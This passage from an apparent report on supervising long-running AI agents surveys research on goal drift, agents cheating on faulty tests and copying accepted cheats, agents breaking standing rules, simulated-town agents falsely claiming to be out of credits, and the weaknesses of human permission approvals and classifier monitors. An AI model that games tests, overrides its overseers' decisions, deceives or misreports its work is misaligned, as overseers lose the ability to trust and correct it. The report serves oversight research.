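OpenAI reported a related weakness in July 2026, after it had paused internal access to a long-running model because of the model's unwanted actions. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This suggests that developers can reduce some drift by training. But OpenAI gives no figures, and it doesn't distinguish between instructions that were no longer in the context and instructions that the model still had but failed to follow.

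In other tests, too, models followed instructions less well as the conversation went on. *SEQUOR* (2026) used 50-turn conversations, and accuracy on even a single constraint fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found that models may be especially likely to stop following prohibitions as a conversation goes on. Models investigated a simulated server fault under eight rules, some requiring something in each answer and others forbidding something. The conversations were far too short to fill the context window, so the rules never dropped out of it. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while it included a required incident number every time. Two other models showed the same pattern, but Gemma 4 31B almost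 never broke a rule.

If Gamage's findings about prohibitions also apply to the hydrologist's two limits, the agent might date and label every note as she asked, and she might wrongly conclude that it was keeping to the limits too. But the experiment's rules were all about formatting and style, and its final request was for a long report, which models often write with bullet points. Opening a forbidden file is more deliberate than slipping into a habitual format, so the experiment's rates may not apply here.

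A model can also drift from an instruction that conflicts with values it acquired in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row, with a standing rule that favoured one value over another and comments in the code that favoured the opposite. When the rule put speed ahead of security, GPT-5 mini complied at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule every time to add a security check. It drifted little when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. The other two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, rarely broke either of these rules.

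An agent that adds an extra security check its overseers decided against has drifted, even though many overseers would welcome one. Some violations in the study may have been mistakes, since a second scoring method, which looked for explicit intent, did not confirm all of them.

Arike and colleagues had noticed something similar while designing their emails. Appeals to the agent's helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty worked better than blunt demands for a change. In the flood run, a comment in old code might warn that forecasts built without recent data put towns at risk. An agent that ignored a crude instruction to use the reserved years might use them after reading this comment, because it appears to be about safety.

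### Cheating that spreads between agents

When a flood agent delegates parts of its work, the agents may also influence one another, because they may see what the others have submitted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on this influence with 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent. Each agent received a programming task with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It was told not to cheat on the test, and to report the problem if it couldn't finish.

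Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated.

Vaid's explanation is that agents take acceptance as permission. When the instructions said that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, even without a cheat to copy. But seeing a cheat also mattered, because it showed agents a method that worked. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated.

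Corrections worked much better before the record showed a cheat as accepted than after. In one experiment, where the record didn't show whether the cheat had passed, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced the number of cheats from 54 in 84 to 18. In another, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, because the record already showed the cheat as accepted. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating from 96% to 68%. An overseer who finds a bad result in shared work should probably remove it as well as mark it as wrong, although Vaid did not test removal.

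This is gaming the measure, but it can also be drift if a group starts honestly and then changes. The experiments mostly compare agents in different conditions, so they show how context can affect a model but don't track how one agent changes over days.

The 94% figure is not an estimate of how often real teams cheat, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every problem had a faulty test, and about four-fifths of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

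For a run with many sessions, the most useful result is that an accepted cheat affected later work more within the same conversation than through notes passed to a fresh agent. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat on the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance.

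Menon and colleagues' models, by contrast, received the full earlier history and often continued its errors. Restarting from short notes may therefore reduce the influence of earlier errors, as long as the harness also restores the brief.

### From a few dozen steps to several weeks

These experiments are much shorter than the flood run. The longest trading simulation lasted 74 quarters, and Saebo and colleagues' agents handled 12 requests. If the flood agent made tool calls at the same rate as the agent that ran an app business for a day, it would make more than 11,000 in ten days.

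The number of decisions is a fairer comparison than token counts, which can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of very long software tasks, the median attempt used 7.6 million tokens, about 76 times the roughly 100,000 in the longest trading runs. But the *SWE-Marathon* total counts the same text again each time the harness sends it back to the model, while the trading figure is the length of the context, which counts each piece of text once. The models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens across all *SWE-Marathon* attempts.

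Even a perfect record in a short test leaves room for drift in a long run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 240 runs had ten scored quarters each, or 2,400 quarters without drift through action. If the quarters were independent, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only drift rates above about 3 in 2,400, or 0.125% per decision. Suppose the flood agent makes 2,000 decisions at which it could depart from the brief, each with that risk:

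chance of at least one departure = 1 − (1 − 0.00125)^2000 ≈ 92%

The true rate may be far lower, but the experiment can't distinguish an agent that would almost certainly stay on course for ten days from one that would probably go off course.

Agents could drift more or less in real work than they do in the simulations. The tests are harsher than most jobs in one way, because few overseers send a stream of messages arguing against their own brief. But they are also easier, because the agent chooses between two goals and the right action is fairly clear, whereas the flood agent has to work out for itself whether another day on gauge records still serves the aim.

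*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes tests in which models managed simulated vending-machine businesses in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that broke down into loops from which it rarely recovered. The breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the context was. Losing track of a business isn't the same as changing its aim, but the result is a reason not to assume that long runs deteriorate smoothly, and a few short tests could easily miss a sudden failure.

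AI Village has the longest record of agents working on real tasks. In 2025 its agents pursued 16 goals, spending 20 to 80 hours on each, a few hours a day. Models from the end of the year stayed on task better than earlier ones, and GPT-5.2 had not abandoned its goals for spreadsheets as o3 had. In August 2026, AI Village reported that many of its agents had drifted over time and that some hardly responded to the stated goal. Its main examples were Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from 2025. The project runs only one copy of each model, with one continuous memory, so it can't show whether another copy would have drifted the same way.

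*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled study that ran five simulated towns for 15 days. Each town had ten agents and the same rules against theft, violence and arson. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four models. Agents based on Grok 4.1 Fast broke these rules in 4.6% of their actions in their single-model town but only 0.4% in the mixed town. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 never broke the rules in their single-model town but did so three times in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. Differences between the towns were visible within the first week.

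Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it, which fits Vaid's results. The Grok comparison supports this better than the Claude one, since three violations are too few to establish a change. But all the agents in the Grok town died within four days, so its rate covers a much shorter and more chaotic period. The published figures come from one representative run per town, using cheaper versions of the models. The comparison also depends on what is measured, since the Claude town had no theft or violence but had the most confirmed deception, mainly agents falsely claiming to have run out of credits.

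None of these longer studies gave an agent a brief like the hydrologist's and measured each day how far its work had strayed from that brief. Researchers could do this by saving the agent's state every evening, starting several copies from it, and giving each copy the same small decision, such as whether to use a file from the reserved years. The main run could continue undisturbed. If one copy in twenty chose wrongly on day two and eight in twenty on day nine, the increase would directly measure drift.

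## What happens to a person who keeps watching

An overseer's attention can change during a run as much as the agent's behaviour can. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied people who monitor machines, and four effects they have found matter for anyone supervising an agent.

The vigilance decrement is a decline in how often a person notices signals as a watch goes on. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated event, such as a request for permission. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss things because they are rare, and it can affect even a rested person. Skill loss happens when people stop doing the work they are supposed to judge.

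| Effect | What brings it on | How quickly | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Continuous watching | Within about half an hour | Breaks and feedback |
| Habituation | Repeated prompts, nearly all harmless | Over dozens of prompts | Fewer and clearer prompts |
| Low-prevalence effect | Targets that hardly ever appear | Once the person has learned that they are rare | Bursts of frequent targets with feedback, at the cost of false alarms |
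| Skill loss | Not doing the task oneself | Probably months or years | Regular practice without the machine |

### Half an hour on watch

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay searched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

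Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth designed. A pointer moved around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report each skip. There were 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one in every hundred movements.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and then more slowly. A half-hour break restored performance completely, and a phone call after an hour encouraging the participant to try harder raised detection sharply. The interruption probably mattered more than the encouragement, since *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

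Many later experiments have found the same decline, and in most of them at least half of it occurred in the first 15 minutes. Even the hydrologist's half-hour session may therefore be long enough for her attention to slip.

People may report fewer signals because they have become worse at telling a signal from a harmless event, or because they now want stronger evidence before they speak up. Signal detection theory separates these by counting false alarms as well as hits:

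d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here d′ is the person's sensitivity, and z converts a rate into a distance along the normal curve. Someone with 85% hits and 5% false alarms has a d′ of about 2.7. If her hits fall to 75% and her false alarms to 2.2%, d′ stays the same, and she has only become more cautious. If her hits fall to 75% but her false alarms stay at 5%, d′ falls to 2.3, and she has become less able to spot the signal.

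Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which of these happens. A recent reanalysis of one large study found better evidence for lapses, when the person isn't paying attention at all, than for a loss of sensitivity. Growing caution can be reasonable, because people often start a watch expecting more signals than there are, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. The hydrologist might do the same if she began the run suspicious and had found nothing serious by day four.

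Reading an agent's log may not produce the same decline as watching a clock. In some experiments, participants monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they still missed many signals. In others, extra complexity made the decline worse. Watching many agents live is the closest match to Mackworth's test. The agent that ran an app business made a tool call about every 77 seconds, so a person watching 50 like it would see a new action roughly every second and a half.

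### Faults that almost never occur

In Mackworth's test, each skip lasted only a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* stresses that a radiologist's scan, by contrast, stays on the screen until she decides to move on. Even so, she can miss a tumour. In breast screening in North America, only three or four women in every thousand have cancer.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues used an artificial baggage-screening task to test how rarity affects the detection of targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. A later study used data from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than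 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

This affects experts too. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also lists airport screeners and drivers among those affected.

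It is less certain why people miss rare targets. Sometimes they get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and respond too fast. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people who searched for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention instead.

The hydrologist will probably find something to correct most mornings, but practice with common faults may do little to help her catch rare ones, because players in the baggage game were sensitive to how often each particular item appeared. Wolfe's group tried mixing in common targets to improve detection of rare ones, and it didn't work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists this among seven remedies the group tested, including slower responses and a second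 searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

An agent might use the reserved river data only once in ten days, among thousands of harmless file reads. The hydrologist can't count on noticing it as she scrolls. Searching the access logs works equally well however rare the event is.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Nearly every request is harmless, so the person approving them is at risk of habituation. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts.

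Sometimes the approval prompts themselves are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever the script contains.

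Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test of how well people review permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

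Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated alternative to permission prompts. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, and the rate stayed flat regardless of session length. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to showing permission prompts.

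The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Both therefore caught 137, and both missed 110. On these figures, human approval was a poor backup as well as a poor main defence. A person who reviewed every command alongside the classifier would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers also caught a smaller share of the commands that the classifier missed (6 of 116, about 5%) than of those it caught (137 of 937, about 15%).

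Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer this result, since fewer interruptions let its agents work longer. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

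The testers also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs and running the command wouldn't have harmed any project of their own. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete a year of her own work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people at different points, not from tracking the same people over time. Habituation may have contributed to the fall, but someone who has answered 50 prompts has also been working for longer and has learned that dangerous prompts are rare, and both of these may have contributed too.

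About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so repetition within the session can't explain most of those approvals. Some testers may already have been in the habit of approving commands in their ordinary work, and others may not have understood the command or cared what it did. The experiment is stronger evidence that this kind of approval fails than of why it fails.

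### Better results with fewer, plainer requests

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found much better results among people with no software background. Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

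This was probably easier than the Anthropic test because there were only 18 requests, each described its effect in plain language, and more than a third were overreach, so participants weren't looking for anything rare. The two studies also measure different failures, since a person might be glad that the assistant phoned the airport without being asked. About 88% approved that call, while 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

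Reducing the number of requests did not help by itself. In another group, a model let through eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participants, who blocked 53.9% of the overreach. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall they blocked about 40% of the overreach, although Yan added extra people to this group after the initial random assignment.

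Anthropic's usage data show a similar contrast between kinds of request. Users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work.

The 97% approval rate alone is a poor measure of carelessness, because most prompts are safe and deserve approval. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a user who catches every dangerous one might approve 97.0% of prompts, while a user who catches none would approve 97.1%. Telling these users apart requires a test with dangerous commands planted among the prompts.

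A 39% rejection rate shows that people read plans closely enough to object, but not that they are good at finding faults in them. A plan offers more to disagree with than a single action does, and a user may reject it because she has changed her mind or prefers another method. Still, one decision about a plan can shape hours of work, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review among the alternatives to approving each action, a practice it describes as showing strain.

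### More work than anyone can read

An overseer who stays perfectly alert may still have too much to read. At OpenAI's rate of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, reading a tenth of the agents' work as fast as they produced it would take her about two and a half hours a day. That is nearly a third of the workday and longer than Mackworth's longest session.

The estimate is rough because an agent may spend much of its running time waiting for a program to finish, which leaves nothing to read, but it can also write far faster than a person reads.

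A reviewer who reads a random tenth of an agent's work will probably miss a fault that appears in only one place. If she notices 60% of the faults in what she reads, her chance of finding that fault is 6%. If the same fault appears in ten places, each with an independent 6% chance of detection, she has about a 46% chance of finding it at least once. Random reading is therefore better for finding repeated faults than single violations, such as one use of the reserved data.

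*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose output grew beyond what its reviewers could handle. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted code changes per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026.

The company roughly met the goal after ten months. It had 3.1 times as many proposed changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so each reviewer's load in lines of code probably more than doubled.

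The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Most of the lost human review was the more careful kind. Human reviews with a written comment fell from 39% of changes to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout, and handled the extra load by approving more changes without comment.

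With fewer human reviews, the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of fixes. Reversals might have risen if the missing reviews had been catching serious faults. Automated review may have caught enough of the problems, or the human reviews may not have been catching many. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss some defects and are a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain, and problems from tangled code can take a long time to appear.

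Other evidence suggests that the pressure is widespread. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said that the number of changes needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public AI projects from 224 organisations. Among people who run fleets of agents, the share of changes reviewed by another person fell below 30%. Their share was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any agent-written changes, compared with 80% for human-written changes generally, so some of the gap reflects who these people are and how they already worked.

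### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the way companies build agents makes these problems worse.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that the more a machine does, the less practice its human operators get and the less they know about what is going on. But they are still expected to take over when the machine fails, which is when the job is hardest. The paper doesn't report an experiment or estimate how quickly operators lose skill.

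Mitchell and colleagues extend this to agents. The user must supervise the agent while trying to get her own work done. It produces more than she can follow and interrupts her for approvals on its own schedule. She falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming code is correct because it passes its tests. Meanwhile, she does less of the work herself, so over time she becomes less able to recognise a bad result.

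They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies use approvals and other signs of user satisfaction to train and evaluate their systems. A tired user approves quickly, especially when a summary is short and confident. If training counts that approval as success, the next version may write more of the summaries that tired people approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly warns that repeated approval of permission requests may reflect fatigue or hurry and isn't good evidence of what the user wants.

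Experiments and company records support the claims about overload and careless approval, but the evidence for skill loss is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on other uses of AI, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code. They give no figures for how much worse people become at overseeing agents. The feedback loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk and haven't measured it.

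Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine only returns something to read, while an agent asks its user to authorise actions within a long plan already under way. They also think that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up, and that better explanations and logs wouldn't solve the problem because a tired person won't read those carefully either.

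### Remedies and their costs

Several remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose would be easy to try on the flood run. Before opening the morning note, the hydrologist could write down what error she expects and what she thinks the agent should do next. This gives her her own view to compare with the agent's, so she is less likely to accept its account simply because she read it first. Once a week, she could adjust the model for one river by hand to keep in practice. A colleague with no stake in the project's success could approve any major change.

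They also suggest planting known errors to check whether the overseer is still paying attention. This might also improve detection, as frequent targets with feedback did in the search experiments. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people read each scan. Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring attention than for restoring it, and even measuring it takes many errors. If the hydrologist caught seven out of ten, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

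Software could watch for warning signs instead, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) cautions that clicking is an unreliable sign of attention, because a person may think hard while barely clicking, or click constantly while taking little in. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. For example, a hydrologist who knew her employer timed her reviews could leave the review window open.

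Breaks and rotation are simpler. They follow directly from Mackworth's results and don't depend on a tired person recognising that she is tired, but they require a second person who understands the work.

### Handing over routine approvals

Anthropic's answer is to stop asking people to approve routine actions. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since their list includes automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement.

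A hypothetical example shows why this could help. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. People who approve each action and catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones would stop about 14. A classifier that catches 89% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones would flag 89 dangerous actions and 999 safe ones. The 1% is an assumption, because Anthropic's announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment. If a person then reviewed only the flagged actions, she would see 1,088 requests instead of 100,000, and about one in twelve would be dangerous instead of one in a thousand. She should therefore have less trouble with both habituation and the rarity of dangerous actions.

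The 11 dangerous actions that the classifier missed would go ahead without anyone seeing them, but people approving everything would let 86 through.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Manual approval is also not always the realistic alternative to auto mode, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

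Bainbridge's problem remains, because Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Such changes are rare, and reviewing them takes close knowledge of the system. Someone who has left everything else to the agent and the classifier may be badly prepared to do it.

On the flood run, a classifier like Anthropic's would probably block a change to the live warning system, because the system is outside the agent's workspace and changing it could do serious harm. It might let the agent open the reserved data, because that destroys nothing. Anthropic lets organisations add rules for actions the classifier must never allow, so the agency could add both of the hydrologist's limits. She could then spend her half-hour reviewing the agent's plan for the next day instead of single commands. Mitchell and colleagues note that even experienced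 developers tend to assume an agent will follow its plan, so she would still have to compare yesterday's plan with what the agent did.

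## What is lost when the overseer goes away and returns

To compare yesterday's plan with what the agent did, the hydrologist has to remember the plan and why she accepted it. Since then she has spent a day on other work and slept. This break in a person's knowledge of a run is called overseer discontinuity. It happens when the same person comes back after hours or days, or when someone else takes over, for example because the hydrologist goes on leave on day seven.

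Gaps in oversight are a separate problem from fatigue. A tired overseer may miss something on the screen in front of her. Sleep restores her attention, but the agent keeps working while she sleeps, so she may read carefully the next morning and still not know that it replaced half the model.

### Three levels of awareness on day six

Researchers who study pilots, nurses and plant operators use the term "situation awareness" for a person's grasp of what is going on. *‘Situation awareness’ in midwifery practice* quotes the most widely used definition, which Mica Endsley published in 1995. It has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen to them in the near future.

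On the sixth morning, perception means knowing that average error is a fifth lower, that the agent has corrected the record of gauge 14, and that a new version of the model is training. The hydrologist can learn all of this in a minute from a progress note.

Comprehension means knowing what those facts imply. Suppose the whole improvement comes from ordinary hours, and forecasts during floods have become worse. She could read every number in the note correctly and still think the run was going well if she hadn't compared the result with the purpose of the brief.

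Projection means predicting where the run is heading. If the agent keeps reducing average error for the remaining five days, its flood forecasts may get even worse, and by day nine it will be too late to rebuild them. To foresee this, the hydrologist has to know the agent's plan and how long each kind of change takes.

According to *Let's put a person back into Cyber-Physical-Social research*, some researchers treat this awareness as something an individual has, and others as a property of the whole system of people and equipment. On the second view, the people and equipment in the flood run might together count as well informed, since the harness's log contains the bad flood results. But the log can't change the plan, so someone with the authority to do that has to know what is in it.

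### Why it is hard to pick up the thread

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, offer an explanation of why people lose their place. Earlier theories often treated goals like a stack of plates, so that finishing one automatically exposed the one beneath. Altmann and Trafton argue instead that people keep goals in ordinary memory, where they fade and compete with one another. In their model, the strength of a goal is its activation:

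activation = ln(*n* / √*T*)

Here *n* is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, and *T* is the time since she formed it. Apart from some random variation, she next acts on the most active goal.

Suppose that at 9:00 the hydrologist decides to check the agent's flood peaks the next day, and thinks about it several times before she stops at 9:30. By 9:00 the next morning, *T* is 48 times as large, and the goal's activation has fallen by about 1.9. To keep it at its 9:30 level, she would have had to think of it about seven times as often overall. These numbers are only illustrative, because Altmann and Trafton tested the model on a puzzle whose moves take seconds. Her other work that day also creates newer goals that compete with this one.

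A cue can bring back a faded goal, but only if the person already associates the two. In the model, she must have noticed the cue when she put the goal aside and must see it again when she returns. For example, a plot of the river that worried her would work as a cue if she had been looking at it when she stopped.

*Task Interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2004) reports an experiment in which 96 students played a game that involved assigning fuel and ammunition to simulated tanks. The computer repeatedly interrupted them with a radar task that lasted 30 to 45 seconds. After an interruption, the students took 3.8 seconds on average to make their next move, compared with 1.9 seconds between moves normally. They were warned two to eight seconds before each interruption, and during the warning half of them could still see the game while the other half saw a blank screen. Seeing the game helped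 students resume faster when the warning lasted eight seconds but made no difference when it lasted two or four, perhaps because people need more than four seconds to fix a cue in memory.

Interruptions also cause mistakes by making people lose their place. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, gave people a task with steps in a fixed order. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled the rate at which people did the wrong step next but didn't increase other errors. People could still do each step properly. A hydrologist who loses her place might check gauge 14 twice and never get to the flood peaks.

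*Interruption of the tower of London task* and Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, both found that people resumed a task more slowly after longer or more demanding interruptions. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that cues helped people resume a puzzle, but that changing the cues during the break made resuming harder. This is a particular problem with agents, which may rename files and redraw plots all night.

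In professional work, resuming a task takes minutes rather than seconds. Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed nearly 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers, counting any gap of 15 minutes or more as a break. Programmers made their first change within a minute in only 10% of the sessions that included editing, and took more than half an hour in about 30%. In the more detailed part of the data, they started editing without first looking at other parts of the code in only 7.5% of sessions.

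Some of that delay was productive, since a programmer may need to investigate a fault for a long time before changing anything. But Parnin and Rugaber also cite a study of software companies in which developers typically needed 15 minutes to recover from an interruption. If the hydrologist needs as long, she will spend half her daily session recovering before she starts to judge anything. She may need longer, because the agent has been changing the work in her absence.

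DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes in several media to resume interrupted work. However, Parnin and Rugaber mention that people who write a note remember the task well but recall less of its context than people who make a mental note. The note "Check flood peaks" may therefore remind the hydrologist of the task but not of the suspicion behind it, so the hydrologist should write down the reason too.

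### What hospitals learned about handovers

Hospital doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift, and mistakes in the handover can injure people. The best-known attempt to improve handovers is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats back what she understood.

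*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports a study of I-PASS among doctors training in paediatrics at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each hospital recorded errors for six months, introduced the method over the next six, and then recorded errors for another six months at the same time of year as the first period. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

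Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

There were no control hospitals, so other improvements in care could explain part of the fall. The nurses who collected the incidents also knew whether the method was in use. But the two doctors who classified each incident did not know, and the rate of unpreventable harm hardly changed, as one would expect if better handovers were responsible.

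Mistakes in diagnosis fell by more than a third, while medication errors, which made up about half of the original total, showed no clear change. This is possibly because a diagnosis depends on understanding how a patient has changed over several shifts, while a doctor can get a dose wrong despite knowing the patient's whole history. Three of the nine hospitals had no significant fall in errors, although their handovers improved too.

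I-PASS also included training. The doctors attended a two-hour workshop and practised in role play, and senior staff watched their handovers and gave feedback. The study therefore can't show how much the format would have helped without the training.

Later evidence is less dramatic. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that written handovers were still better after 18 months on eight of nine measures, but readmissions and several complications had not changed significantly. Many things besides handovers affect those outcomes, so the lack of significant change is weak evidence against the method. Hospitals have adopted I-PASS widely, but *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* treats its long-term use by more experienced doctors as an open question.

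### When the agent writes the handover

The hydrologist can question the agent at any hour, which gives her one advantage over a doctor starting a shift, whose colleague has written the hospital note and gone home. She can ask the agent for the command that produced a number or have it redraw a plot for a single storm.

But unlike a doctor's note about a patient, the agent's note describes its own work. A doctor can usually report that a patient had a bad night without admitting a mistake. An agent that reports wasting a day has to admit its own failure, and agents tend to judge their own work generously. Hospital staff were also present all night, whereas nobody has watched the flood run since yesterday morning.

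Questioning the agent helps less than it seems to. If the hydrologist asks why it gave up on an idea, the agent writes a new explanation, which may be fluent and wrong. She will do better to ask for things she can check, such as the output of the test that made it give up.

The step where the receiver repeats back what she heard needs a similar change. If she sends her understanding to the agent and it agrees, she learns only that her version matches the agent's. She could instead write down what she should see if the note is right, such as smaller errors for last spring's flood, and then check for it.

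### How a laboratory reviewed its agents

Passi and Singh saw how much a reviewer has to know. In fieldwork that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, they followed a team of biologists and computer scientists who test agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. The team sets a task, lets the agent run without watching it continuously, and examines the results and logs afterwards, so its members are in much the same position as a returning overseer. However, their tasks were well defined, and they were testing agents rather than depending on one for days.

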